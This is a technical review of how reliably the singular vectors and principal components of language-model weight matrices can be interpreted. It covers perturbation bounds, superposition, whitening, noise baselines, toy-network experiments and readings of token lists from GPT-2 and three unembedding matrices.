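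$$\sin\theta_j \le \frac{2\,\|\hat\Sigma - \Sigma\|}{\min(\lambda_{j-1}-\lambda_j,\ \lambda_j-\lambda_{j+1})},$$

where $\|\hat\Sigma - \Sigma\|$ is the largest singular value of the disturbance. In words, an eigenvector is safe when the disturbance is small compared with the gap to its nearest neighbour. For the variances 25 and 4 the bound is 2.7 degrees, twice the actual turn. For 25 and 24 the right-hand side equals 1, which allows any angle up to 90 degrees and so guarantees nothing. The bound covers the worst case. *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (2025) derives one that works better when the disturbance is uncorrelated with the original matrix.

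For a band of directions, the denominator contains only the gaps at the band's two edges. Suppose the example has a third coordinate with variance 4, and every off-diagonal entry is 0.5. The two leading eigenvectors then turn by about 23 degrees within their plane, while the plane tilts by only about 2 degrees. The projector onto the plane does not depend on the axes chosen inside it, so the change that ruins the interpretation of either vector would hardly affect a spectral filter.

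This argument requires a clear gap in the singular values at each edge, but twenty bands of equal size have an edge after every 5% of the directions, regardless of where the gaps are. If the spectrum is smooth, the theorem guarantees very little about such a band. In practice, the bands usually change less than the theorem allows, because a disturbance mixes two directions roughly in proportion to its off-diagonal entry for that pair divided by the difference in their variances. Most of the mixing across an edge therefore involves directions close to it. Single vectors are least reliable inside a long run of nearly equal values, such as the plateau in Qwen's singular values.

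The weights of a trained model are fixed, so the singular vectors of its unembedding matrix have no sampling error. The relevant variation is between training runs. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) accept that researchers can describe the geometry of one model, but argue that a finding must hold across random seeds and training runs before anyone attributes it to more than a single run.

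Even with wide gaps between singular values, the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, because $Wv_i = \sigma_i u_i$ still holds if $u_i$ and $v_i$ both change sign. Anyone who averages a direction over several runs has to align the signs first, or the vectors may cancel.

### Perpendicular axes for overlapping features

Suppose two features $a$ and $b$ vary independently, each with variance 1, and the model writes them along directions 60 degrees apart. With the horizontal axis midway between them, the directions are $f = (0.87, 0.5)$ and $g = (0.87, -0.5)$, and the hidden state is $h = af + bg$. Its covariance is

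$$ff^\top + gg^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The principal components lie along $f+g$ and $f-g$, with eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5. Their scores are $0.87(a+b)$ and $0.5(a-b)$, so neither component is a feature.

The components may still look like features. If $a$ measured how medical a text is and $b$ how legal, a reader could sensibly label the components "professional writing" and "medical versus legal". More data wouldn't reveal the mistake, since the gap between the variances, 1.5 and 0.5, is wide and the components are stable. No other method that uses only the covariance could reveal it either, because two independent features that did lie along $f+g$ and $f-g$, with those same variances, would produce the same matrix.

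The error is smaller for a dominant feature. If $a$ has variance 4 instead of 1, the leading component lies 7 degrees from $f$, while the other lies 37 degrees from $g$. This may partly explain why word2vec's first few components had recognisable themes and its hundredth did not.

In general, the decomposition recovers independent features only if their directions are perpendicular and their variances differ. But directions of meaning often overlap. In the experiment by Kozlowski and colleagues, moving "winter" towards "beautiful" also moved it towards "kind".

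### More features than dimensions

If three independent features of variance 1 lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, their covariance is $1.5$ times the identity matrix, so every direction in the plane has the same variance. The decomposition returns two arbitrary axes, and nothing in its output indicates that there were three features.

This is a small case of superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not orthogonal. A matrix with $d$ columns has at most $d$ singular directions in the hidden space, so a model of width 5,120 yields at most 5,120 of them, however many features it stores. The number of features could be far larger. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that it can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if a linear readout must be able to recover every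 feature. Their theorem is about capacity and doesn't establish how many features any trained model stores.

When an embedding space has more features than dimensions, at least some features have no component of their own. A leading component might still be interpretable if many related features point in roughly the same direction, because it would then lie near their average and represent the broad theme they share.

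### Choices that change the ordering

The four-token unembedding from the first section has the rows $(3,1)$, $(3,-1)$, $(-3,1)$ and $(-3,-1)$. Its first direction separates animals from cities, and its second separates cat from dog and Paris from Rome. The table gives the tokens' mean squared score on each direction under several choices a researcher might make before decomposing.

| Matrix | First direction | Second direction | Larger |
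|---|---|---|---|
| Rows as given | 9 | 1 | first |
| $(0,5)$ added to every row, no centring | 9 | 26 | second |
| Normalisation weights $(0.5, 2)$ folded in | 2.25 | 4 | second |
| Centred, tokens weighted by frequency | 0.36 | 1 | second |
| Whitened | 1 | 1 | tie |

Adding $(0,5)$ to every row doesn't affect the predictions, and centring would undo it. Without centring, the shift makes the second direction the largest.

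Normalisation weights raise a similar issue. Before the unembedding, many models multiply each coordinate of the normalised hidden state by a learned weight. A researcher can multiply these weights into the unembedding before decomposing it, as Xu does, or leave them out. In models whose normalisation also subtracts the hidden state's average, Xu removes the direction that this subtraction erases, because changes along it cannot affect the logits.

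For the frequency row, suppose cat and dog each make up 49.5% of the text and the two cities 0.5% each. Animals are then 99% of the tokens, so the distinction between animals and cities accounts for little variance. Frequency weighting is appropriate for questions about the tokens that occur in text, but it can reverse the ranking of directions given by an unweighted decomposition, which is better for measuring how far a direction moves the logits of the whole vocabulary.

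Yao and colleagues make a more general point that covers all these cases. Ranking directions by variance requires an inner product, which defines lengths and angles. Any invertible linear map preserves the number of independent directions, but only rotations and uniform rescaling are certain to preserve the leading principal subspace.

### Whitening and the causal inner product

The predictions of a model don't determine its inner product. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, show this with a change of coordinates. Replace each token row $w_t$ by $Aw_t + c$ and each final hidden state $h$ by $A^{-\top}h$, where $A$ is any invertible matrix and $c$ any fixed vector. The new logit is

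$$(A^{-\top}h)^\top(Aw_t + c) = h^\top w_t + h^\top A^{-1}c.$$

The last term is the same for every token, so the softmax probabilities don't change.

In the four-token model, we can make such a change by dividing the first column of the unembedding by 3 and multiplying the first coordinate of the hidden state by 3. The hidden state $(2, 0.5)$ becomes $(6, 0.5)$ and the row for cat becomes $(1,1)$, so the logit of cat is still 6.5. But both singular values are now 2, so neither direction ranks above the other.

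This particular rescaling is called whitening, and it has the same effect on any unembedding. Let $C$ be the centred matrix with $n$ tokens and the decomposition $USV^\top$, and assume that none of its singular values is zero. Its covariance is $C^\top C/n = VS^2V^\top/n$. Multiplying $C$ by the inverse square root of this covariance gives

$$USV^\top \cdot \sqrt{n}\,VS^{-1}V^\top = \sqrt{n}\,UV^\top,$$

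so all the singular values equal $\sqrt n$. There is no longer a top band or a bottom band.

*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) shows that the whitened length of a change $x$ to the hidden state is $\|Cx\|/\sqrt n$, the root-mean-square change in the centred logits. All directions rank equally after whitening because it measures each step by its effect on the logits, which is the same quantity the singular values ranked.

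Park and colleagues had a semantic reason for whitening. They wanted concepts that can vary independently, such as English versus French and male versus female, to be perpendicular. If such concepts are also uncorrelated among words drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, one suitable rule is

$$\langle x, y\rangle_C = x^\top \mathrm{Cov}(w)^{-1} y,$$

which they call the causal inner product. Their assumptions leave $d$ scale factors free, and they set them all to 1 without a principle that singles out this choice.

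In Llama 2 7B, most of the 27 concept directions tested were nearly perpendicular under this rule, apart from groups of related concepts such as verb forms. Adding the male-to-female direction to a hidden state raised the probability of "queen" relative to "king" but barely changed the probability of "King" relative to "king".

The near-right angles are weak evidence. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) applied the same whitening to nonsense categories, including one that contained "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". They found much the same geometry for these categories, for opposites such as joy and sadness, and for an untrained, random unembedding. Whitening spreads the token vectors apart, and random vectors in $d$ dimensions are already nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt d$. This objection doesn't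 affect the intervention on "king" and "queen", which is better evidence.

Another test, in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026), looked for a practical benefit by carrying concept directions from one language to another, with and without whitening, in 17 models and four language pairs. Whitening with the true covariance beat the plain method in 50.3% of comparisons, while whitening with a fake covariance that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors beat it in 51.0%. The true eigenvectors therefore gave no detectable advantage, but whitening hardly helped in either form, so this task may be a poor place to look for one.

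There are reasons to consider the ordinary inner product, although doubts about the causal one don't make it correct. Gradient descent works in the model's actual coordinates, and in the linear theories it selects, from many equivalent models, the one whose unembedding and hidden states have the same singular values. Park and colleagues' change of coordinates also treats the hidden states as free vectors, but in a real transformer the final normalisation divides by ordinary length, so the other weights can't compensate for every possible $A$. The spectrum may therefore reflect how the model was trained, even though the model's predictions alone don't determine it.

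An attention head compares positions through the dot products of query and key vectors. Multiplying the query matrix by an invertible matrix $\Lambda$ and the key matrix by $\Lambda^{-\top}$ leaves these dot products unchanged. Yao and colleagues conclude that lengths and angles among queries or keys aren't properties of the function the model computes. In models that encode position by rotating queries and keys, fewer choices of $\Lambda$ leave the dot products unchanged, but some still do.

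### Noise and small singular values

A matrix of pure noise also has a top band and a bottom band. If an $n \times d$ matrix with $n \ge d$ has independent entries with mean zero and variance $s^2$, its singular values almost all fall between

$$s\sqrt n\left(1 - \sqrt{d/n}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad s\sqrt n\left(1 + \sqrt{d/n}\right)$$

when the matrix is large. The Marchenko-Pastur law gives these limits and the distribution of values between them. The unembedding of Llama 2 13B has 32,000 rows and 5,120 columns, so $\sqrt{d/n} = 0.4$. Random entries in a matrix of that shape would give singular values from 0.6 to 1.4 times $s\sqrt n$, with the largest more than twice the smallest. Singular values outside the range suggest that training has left structure in the matrix.

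Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, made this comparison for the attention and feedforward matrices of BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. They did not study the unembedding. The query, key and value matrices had many singular values above the range, while those of the attention output matrix mostly fell within it. Some feedforward matrices had singular values both above and below the range.

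To see whether these outliers matched the data, Staats and colleagues compared each singular vector with the principal components of the matrix's inputs and recorded the largest dot product. In one BERT feedforward matrix, this overlap exceeded 0.5 for outliers at both ends of the spectrum and was considerably lower in between. A random vector in BERT's 768 dimensions would have an overlap of roughly 0.1. In Pythia's feedforward matrices, the overlap for the smallest singular values appeared only late in training.

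They then deleted a tenth of the singular values at a time from every Pythia matrix of a given type. Deleting the largest tenth raised perplexity (the exponential of the loss) most. But in the feedforward matrices, deleting the smallest tenth raised it more than deleting a tenth from the middle.

BERT's first feedforward matrix is four times as tall as it is wide, so random entries would give no singular value below about a third of the largest. A much smaller value means training has suppressed that direction, which can be as useful as amplifying another. Random entries in a square matrix can give singular values near zero, so a small value alone is not evidence of learning there.

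Staats and colleagues also argue that small singular values matter mainly after fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific task. Deleting the smallest tenth of BERT's singular values before fine-tuning it on yes-or-no questions kept accuracy within the variation between random seeds, while deleting them after fine-tuning reduced accuracy sharply. However, a model fine-tuned after the deletion can repair the damage during training, so the contrast doesn't prove that fine-tuning stores its results in the corresponding directions.

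These results rule out the assumption that small components are just noise, but they don't show what, if anything, the components mean. An unembedding can also depart from the Marchenko-Pastur range simply because some token rows are much longer than others, which widens the spectrum even when all the rows point in random directions. A fairer baseline would keep the length of each row and randomise only its direction.

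### Stability checks and other axes

A bootstrap shows which components depend on the particular sample. The researcher repeatedly resamples documents with replacement, decomposes each resample, and compares the results with the original. Single vectors can be compared by their absolute dot product, which ignores their arbitrary sign. For bands, the singular values of $\hat V_b^\top V_b$ are the cosines of the principal angles between the original and resampled subspaces. The bootstrap assumes that the resampled units are independent, so resampling whole documents is safer than resampling neighbouring token positions.

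A fixed weight matrix has no documents to resample, but resampling the vocabulary shows whether a few tokens determine a direction. Retraining with other seeds is a more direct test. Each run may rotate the hidden space, so comparisons between runs should use the token scores $u_i$ rather than the directions $v_i$.

Gap checks take less computation. They compare the gaps at a band's edges with the likely size of the disturbance, and they favour edges at real drops in the spectrum over edges at every 5%. They require an estimate of the disturbance. Both checks test only stability, and the misleading components in the 60-degree example would pass them easily.

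Another remedy is to keep a stable subspace and choose new axes inside it. Varimax, a method from factor analysis, rotates perpendicular axes so that, as far as possible, each token has either a large score or one near zero on each axis. If $b_{tk}$ is the score of token $t$ on axis $k$, varimax maximises the variance of $b_{tk}^2$ over tokens, summed over the axes. Suppose four tokens lie at $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$. Their variance is the same in every direction, so principal component analysis can't determine the axes. On the original axes the squared scores are 0 or 1, with a variance of 0.25 per axis. After a 45-degree rotation they are all 0.5, with no variance, so varimax selects the original axes. The method assumes that each token involves few features, and it can't recover features whose directions aren't perpendicular.

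Independent component analysis can handle overlap. It whitens the data, then looks for the rotation that makes the scores as independent as possible. In the 60-degree example, whitening turns the two scores into $0.71(a+b)$ and $0.71(a-b)$, and a 45-degree rotation gives back $a$ and $b$. The covariance is not enough to find that rotation. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) points out that whitened data remain white under every rotation, so only third and higher moments, such as skewness, can distinguish the axes. The method assumes that the features are independent and that at most one of them is normally distributed. If $a$ and $b$ were both normal, the whitened data would form a round cloud and every rotation would fit equally well.

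Rotating the embeddings also preserves their dot products, so any task that uses only cosine similarity gives the same score for every choice of axes. The standard method returns at most $d$ components, so under superposition it too must leave some features without an axis.

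## Models and simulations with known features

In a small network with an artificial task, or in simulated data, researchers choose the features, so they can check whether singular directions match them. They cannot do this for a large language model because nobody has a full list of its features. The studies below mostly apply principal component analysis to activations or measurements, not to an unembedding matrix, but they rank directions by variance in the same way.

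### An easy feature and a hard one

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small feedforward network to answer two yes-or-no questions about a string of zeros and ones. The easy question was whether one particular digit was 1, and the hard question was whether an odd number of four other digits were 1. The remaining digits were noise. The two answers were statistically independent, each was "yes" half the time, and the network had a separate output for each. By the end of training, it answered both questions perfectly on strings it hadn't seen.

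They then examined the penultimate layer, whose activations are one linear step away from the answers. They used linear regression to predict the activations from each feature's value, and took the share of variance explained as a measure of how strongly the layer represented that feature. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one around 5%. Along the first two principal components, the strings formed two clusters according to the easy answer, and the hard answer was barely visible.

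A balanced yes-or-no feature that moves the activations by a vector $\delta$ between "no" and "yes" contributes $\|\delta\|^2/4$ to the variance. A tenfold gap in variance therefore means that the easy feature moves the activations about $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ times as far as the hard one. The output layer can compensate with a weight about 3.2 times as large for the hard feature, so the network can answer both questions equally well.

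Lampinen and colleagues also checked that the network uses the vectors that the regression found. Adding or subtracting a multiple of the easy feature's vector flipped the easy answer for every string and left the hard answers unchanged. Doing the same with the hard feature's vector flipped the hard answers and left the easy ones unchanged, except when the multiple was extremely large. Flipping the hard answers took a smaller change than flipping the easy ones.

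Filtering by variance gave a misleading picture of the same kind of network. With only the top two components kept, accuracy stayed perfect on the easy answers but fell to chance on the hard ones, and it stayed at chance until at least four components were kept. Training on more easy features moved the hard feature further down the variance ranking. Removing the top components instead harmed the easy features more than the hard one.

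Ignoring variance by weighting every direction equally, as whitening does, wouldn't solve the problem. The network has two outputs, so at most two directions in its penultimate layer can affect its answers. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the rest are irrelevant to its behaviour. With equal weighting, the analysis would mostly measure these irrelevant directions.

### Where the gap comes from

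Learning order appears to explain only part of the gap between the easy and hard features. The network learned the easy feature almost at once, but when Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature to completion before introducing the easy one, the gap narrowed and the easy feature still dominated.

Another part of the explanation is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. It might first count how many of the four inputs are 1, then check whether the count is odd. The count takes up variance that a regression on the final yes-or-no answer doesn't attribute to the hard feature. To include such intermediate steps, the researchers ran the regression on all sixteen patterns of the four inputs. A large gap remained when both features were trained together, but it disappeared when the hard feature was trained first, and in some cases the hard feature accounted for slightly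 more variance than the easy one. This correction requires knowing in advance which inputs matter, which is rarely possible in a language model.

A feature's frequency also affects how much variance it explains. In another experiment, the network learned two easy and two hard features, with one of each present in 50% of the examples and the other in 10%. The rare features explained less variance than common ones of equal difficulty, although the network got all four right. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that common features receive more updates and so develop earlier. Some of the difference, however, follows from how variance is calculated. A yes-or-no feature that is present a fraction $p$ of the time and shifts the activations by $\delta$ contributes a variance of $p(1-p)\|\delta\|^2$. Since $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for the common feature and 0.09 for the rare one, the rare feature would have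 only 36% as much variance even if both shifted the activations equally far.

Most training methods produced this bias toward the easy feature, and deeper networks had larger gaps. But a network trained with Adam, a common training algorithm, and moderate dropout (randomly switching off units during training) slightly favoured the hard feature by the end of training, though the easy feature had dominated earlier.

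### Transformers and image models

To test a more relevant architecture, Lampinen and colleagues trained small encoder-decoder transformers to read a string of letters and output eight classifications of it in sequence. In the layer just before the decoder's logits, simple features, such as an exact match to a given letter, generally explained more variance than complex ones. Features the model had to output early in the sequence also generally explained more variance than later ones. The researchers shuffled the output order across 128 datasets, so differences in difficulty don't explain the effect of position.

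The most strongly represented feature also depended on the layer. In one task, transformers classified strings of nested brackets. The last encoder layer mostly represented nesting depth, whereas the last decoder layer mostly represented the type of the first bracket, which can be identified without knowing how the brackets are nested. Decomposing only one layer would therefore have led to different conclusions about what the model mainly represented, depending on the layer chosen.

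With artificial English sentences, the number of possible answers affected how much variance a feature explained. Near the output, a noun's identity explained much more variance than whether it was singular or plural. This makes sense, since each possible answer has its own logit. For the same reason, a feature that helps a language model choose among thousands of nouns might explain more variance than a two-way grammatical distinction, but the experiment doesn't test this.

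Difficulty alone can't predict the direction of the bias. Image networks of one kind, trained to report an object's colour, texture and shape, represented colour most strongly, and colour was also the easiest to learn. ResNets, which add each layer's output to a running sum much as transformers do, represented shape most strongly, although they too learned colour first. In a version with three objects and two-way answers, the ResNets no longer favoured shape. A feature's dominance in the top components of an unfamiliar model therefore isn't enough to determine whether the feature is simple, common or learned early.

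### Comparing one network with another

Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, compares two systems without matching their coordinates. The researcher records each system's activations for the same inputs, measures the distance between every pair of inputs within each system, and correlates the two lists of distances. In the network with two features, a difference in the easy feature adds about ten times as much to the squared distance as a difference in the hard one, so the comparison mostly reflects the easy feature.

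The errors can be large. A network that computed both features looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature, and very different from one that computed only the hard feature. Networks trained on the same hard task could even look less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy tasks. Lampinen and colleagues got qualitatively similar results with cosine distance, so the errors didn't come from the choice of Euclidean distance.

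Regression has the same weakness. A model that contained only the easy feature could explain over half the variance in the penultimate layer, and adding the hard feature would raise that by only about five percentage points. Someone judging the first model by variance explained could easily think it was nearly complete, even though it missed half of what the network does.

The bias can also affect later learning. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the finished representations to predict a label that each feature predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. The extra variance therefore influenced the new classifiers, even though it had not affected the original network's accuracy.

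### How often components match true sources

Hope, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the construct validity of Principal Components Analysis*, measured how well PCA recovered the hidden sources in thousands of simulated systems. Each system had 2, 5 or 10 sources that jointly produced 100 measurements. The researchers varied the strength, correlation and distribution of the sources, the way the sources combined, the sample size and the noise, and ran 1,000 simulations of each configuration.

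A component counted as a success if it passed three tests of statistical significance. It had to correlate with a true source, do so more strongly than any other component did, and correlate with that source more strongly than with any other. The average success rate was 57.9% with two sources, 34.9% with five and 19.8% with ten.

The method worked almost perfectly, but only when the sources were uncorrelated, differed in strength and combined linearly, and their weights on the measurements averaged zero. The table gives the best success rate that any configuration reached when one of these conditions was not met.

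| Condition changed | 2 sources | 5 sources | 10 sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Sources correlated | 100% | 77.1% | 55.8% |
| Sources equally strong | 97.9% | 79.0% | 60.0% |
| Sources combine non-linearly | 100% | 80.7% | 75.4% |
| All weights positive | 80.4% | 77.1% | 75.4% |

Equally strong sources cause trouble because directions with nearly equal variance have no stable order. The condition on weights surprised Hope and colleagues, but it is largely another form of the problem of overlapping features. If each source has 100 random weights, the sources are nearly perpendicular when the weights average zero, but when the weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two sources have an expected cosine of about 0.75, which puts them about 41 degrees apart. The first component then falls between them. In 69 configurations, all with positive weights, the first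 component succeeded less than 10% of the time while the second succeeded more than 90%.

A component's share of variance was a poor predictor of its success rate. The correlation between the two was 0.24 among systems with two sources and −0.13 among systems with ten. Hope and colleagues also tested replication by drawing a second sample from each system and checking whether the same components came back. Whatever replication rate they required, the components that met it had less than a 40% chance of reaching a success rate of 60%. Components can replicate without matching anything in the system, because two samples with the same covariance give the same components.

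They also estimated the success rate for real language scores from 1,367 stroke survivors by searching for simulated systems with a similar covariance matrix. The best match in one search had ten sources and gave the three components success rates of 1.7%, 53.0% and 52.8%. A wider search found a system with 48 sources, which gave rates of 0.0%, 5.8% and 6.7%. The two systems fitted the real covariance almost equally well, with average errors of 0.127 and 0.126, so the fit gave little basis for choosing between a moderate chance of success and almost none.

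These percentages don't apply to language models. The averages depend on which configurations the researchers included, and the systems tested had at least ten times as many measurements as sources. Under superposition, components can't match features one to one.

### Waves from data without waves

Components can also have a striking shape that corresponds to no feature at all. The clearest example is a random walk, in which a point takes one random step after another. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that when such a walk has many steps and far more dimensions than steps, its principal components are waves. Over $n$ steps, the score on component $k$ at time $t$ is proportional to

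$$\cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right),$$

and the component's share of the variance is $6/(\pi^2k^2)$. The first component gets about 61% and the second about 15%.

Principal component analysis of a random walk in many dimensions produces cosine waves because the steps are almost perpendicular to one another. If each step has length one, the dot product of the positions after $s$ and $t$ steps is roughly the number of steps they share, which is the smaller of $s$ and $t$. Every such walk therefore has nearly the same table of dot products, whatever path it took, and principal component analysis computes the scores from that table alone. Since $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, a plot of the first two scores is a parabola, which someone could mistake for a trajectory with a turning point.

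Small misalignments can produce extra components too. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives an example with one bell-shaped signal, $z(t)$, that many neurons share. The demixed-analysis paper supposes that each neuron $i$ responds with its own strength $a_i$ and a small time shift $\tau_i$, so that its activity is

$$a_i z(t + \tau_i) \approx a_i z(t) + a_i\tau_i z'(t).$$

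The second term has the shape of the signal's slope. It produces another component, with a rise and a dip, even though there is only one signal.

Neuroscientists often encounter such patterns, which Shinn (2023) calls "phantom oscillations". In a commentary on that work, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) warn that the statistical features these methods optimise don't always agree with the most intuitive explanation. Economists have a similar problem with data that drift over time. In *Spurious Factor Analysis*, Onatski and Wang (2021) show that a few factors can appear to account for most of the drift, and they advise researchers always to repeat the analysis on the differences between successive values. For a random walk, those differences are the independent steps, so the waves disappear.

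The positions in a text also form a sequence, so if hidden states drift gradually from one token to the next, the drift alone could produce a smooth rise and fall along a document. The same check on differences would help show whether it does. The waves that Karkada and colleagues derived for the months are less of a concern, because the order of the months is real information.

### A model of atomic nuclei

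*From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) examines whether all interpretable components are accidents of this kind, using networks that predict properties of atomic nuclei. Each network received the number of protons and the number of neutrons as tokens with learned embeddings, as in a language model. The main target was binding energy, the energy needed to pull a nucleus apart. Physicists have a good formula for it, which gave the researchers an approximate reference to check the networks against.

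The first test used a spectral filter, and a relatively small number of principal components of the embeddings or activations recovered most of the network's accuracy.

Kitouni and colleagues also compared components of the penultimate layer with terms from nuclear theory. The first resembled the formula's largest term, which grows with the total number of protons and neutrons. The fifth had a staircase pattern like the correction for "magic numbers", the counts at which nuclei are unusually stable. The seventh alternated between odd and even numbers, like the term for particles that pair up. They chose these matches by cosine similarity and by eye from many possible pairs, so some resemblance could be due to chance. But smoothness can't easily explain the odd-even pattern, because that pattern puts neighbouring numbers far apart.

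Components defined only by variance revealed that the numbers formed a helix in the embeddings. Further experiments count against this being a phantom oscillation, though a smooth curve through an ordered sequence might suggest one. The helix appeared only in networks that had learned to predict binding energy, and the network uses it in its predictions. When the researchers fitted a helix to the embeddings and stretched it, the predictions shifted by a constant amount, much as they would if the formula's largest term changed.

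### When variance and importance agree

The results from Kitouni and Lampinen differ partly because of their tasks. Binding energy is a single number, most of its variation follows the size of the nucleus, and the loss was squared error. A component that tracks size will therefore have high variance and reduce the loss most. Lampinen and colleagues gave each of the two features its own output and counted errors on both equally, so a feature's variance was not tied to its importance. A language model's task has elements of both. Some distinctions affect the prediction at almost every position, while others rarely matter but determine which token is correct when they do.

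The experiments with two features show that variance and importance can diverge, even by a factor of ten, in a network that has fully learned its task. They can't show how often this happens in large language models, because the networks were tiny, the features were made independent, and the tasks required little of the context-dependent processing that language models do. Deleting the smallest singular values of Pythia's feedforward matrices did more damage than deleting middle ones, which suggests that the problem also occurs outside toy networks. A later section covers low-variance directions at the final hidden state.

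There are also good reasons to look at high-variance directions first. The easy feature did control half of the network's answers. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge this, and regard the bias as a limit on complete understanding rather than a reason to abandon the analysis. They also cite work by Fel and colleagues on a ResNet trained on ordinary photographs, in which simpler features tended to matter more to the network's decisions, although complex ones still contributed. For language models, Kitouni and colleagues point to a 2024 compression method by Ashkboos and colleagues, which projects activations onto their principal components and makes the model smaller with little loss of performance.

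In 2023 Friedman and colleagues simplified a transformer by keeping only the top principal components of its keys and queries. The simplified model was accurate on data like its training data but failed on harder tests. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the harder cases may depend on complex features with little variance, which the simplification removes. A filter that barely changes the average loss on ordinary text could therefore remove something the model needs for unusual text, so tests of a spectral band should include difficult examples as well as typical ones.

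## Reading token lists off the singular vectors

The simplest way to look for meaning in a singular vector is to list the tokens that score highest on it and name what they share. For an unembedding matrix, the scores are the entries of $u_i$. In the four-token model, the labels would be "animals" for one end of the first direction and "cities" for the other. The method needs only the weights and the vocabulary, but it relies on a person to spot a theme in a short list, and people can easily see themes that aren't there.

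### Attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2

In 2022 Beren Millidge and Sid Black, at the AI safety company Conjecture, applied this method to matrices inside the layers of GPT-2 models. They decomposed the matrices that determine what each attention head writes into the residual stream, and the input and output matrices of the MLPs. These matrices have singular vectors in the space of hidden states, and multiplying one of those vectors by the unembedding gives every token a score, much as the logit lens does for a hidden state.

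Many of the lists were easy to label. In one attention head in layer 22 of the 24-layer GPT-2 medium, the second vector listed words about writing, the next two listed words about recording, and a later one listed words about social media. Another head in the same layer had vectors for cold, water, killing and dogs. Some vectors had opposite themes at their two ends, such as fire and ice. The first vector usually just listed very common or very rare tokens (see the next section).

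Millidge and Black labelled 960 singular vectors by hand, 40 from the input matrix of each MLP in GPT-2 medium. They accepted a theme only if roughly 70–80% of the listed tokens fitted it. Most vectors in the late layers met this threshold, but few in the earliest layers did. They also had GPT-3 label the first 30 vectors of the MLP matrices in three sizes of GPT-2. The share of vectors with a theme often rose from 40–50% in early layers to 80–90% in late ones.

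In the hand labels, themes became rarer further down the spectrum, whereas GPT-3 reported them in about 70–80% of vectors at every rank down to the thirtieth. GPT-3 also tended to invent themes for lists that had none, and a second prompt that checked its answers only partly corrected this.

As a baseline, Millidge and Black decomposed matrices of random numbers and saw no themes in the resulting token lists. The singular vectors of a random matrix are random directions, so the comparison suggests that training aligned the trained matrices with groups of related tokens. The comparison doesn't show that the singular vectors are better axes than others in the same subspace. One could test that by randomly rotating the leading singular vectors of a single matrix within the subspace they span, then labeling the original and rotated lists without knowing which was which.

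Other researchers soon objected that noise mixes singular vectors with nearly equal singular values. Millidge and Black replied that their plot had made the values look closer than they were. Another objection was that latent semantic analysis also produces readable dimensions, from just a table of word counts. Readable lists may therefore reflect only simple associations between words.

Unreadable lists are only weak evidence that a matrix has no clear function. The method had little success with the matrices that determine which tokens an attention head attends to. Millidge and Black suspect that these matrices often perform operations that don't depend on which words are involved, such as finding the token before a given one. A list of tokens might not reveal a function like that.

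### Three unembedding matrices

In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) applied the method directly to the unembeddings of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B. For each of the 30 vectors with the largest singular values, the code lists the 20 highest-scoring tokens.

Miyashita also measures how close together the listed tokens are. If $w_a$ is the unembedding row of the $a$-th token in a list of $k$, the Vocabulary Cluster Score of vector $i$ is the average cosine similarity over all pairs in the list,

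$$\mathrm{VCS}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{pairs } (a,\,b)} \cos(w_a, w_b),$$

where $N = k(k-1)/2$ is the number of pairs.

The score is 1 if all the rows point the same way and near 0 if they are unrelated. The table gives the results for the instruction-tuned models.

| Model | Tokens | Width | Mean score | Highest score | Tokens on the highest-scoring vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 201,088 | 2,880 | 0.14 | 0.30 | punctuation and words such as "the" |
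| Gemma-2-2B | 256,000 | 2,304 | 0.39 | 0.88 | old English spelling |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 151,936 | 1,536 | 0.25 | 0.64 | Korean characters |

The old spellings, such as "itſelf" and "Houſe", use the long s (ſ), which printers dropped around 1800. Miyashita infers from these clusters how each company selected its training data. For example, Gemma's data would include many digitised old books, and Qwen's a large volume of Korean.

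Some of the scores are inconsistent. The text gives Qwen scores of 0.66 on other vectors, above the table's maximum of 0.64. The first vector of GPT-OSS scores 0.30 in the table but 0.41 in the appendix. This might be because the appendix lists 15 tokens per vector instead of 20. If so, the score depends heavily on how many tokens are listed.

### Form and meaning

Several of Miyashita's labels name a topic for tokens that also share a written form. The tokens for the eighth vector of GPT-OSS include "INTERNAL", "SINGLE", "VALID", "RESULT" and "REQUIRED", which Miyashita calls formal specification vocabulary. They also include "SOME", which is hardly technical but is also in capitals. The tokens for the ninth vector, labelled software engineering, include "Instances", "Arguments" and "Errors", but also "Items", "Events" and "Features". Nearly all are capitalised plurals.

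The full column of scores could help distinguish the two explanations. If the eighth vector is about specifications, "internal" and "valid" in lower case should also score well above average. If it is about capital letters, unrelated words such as "BANANA" should score well. The published lists contain only the extreme tokens, so they aren't enough to show which explanation is right.

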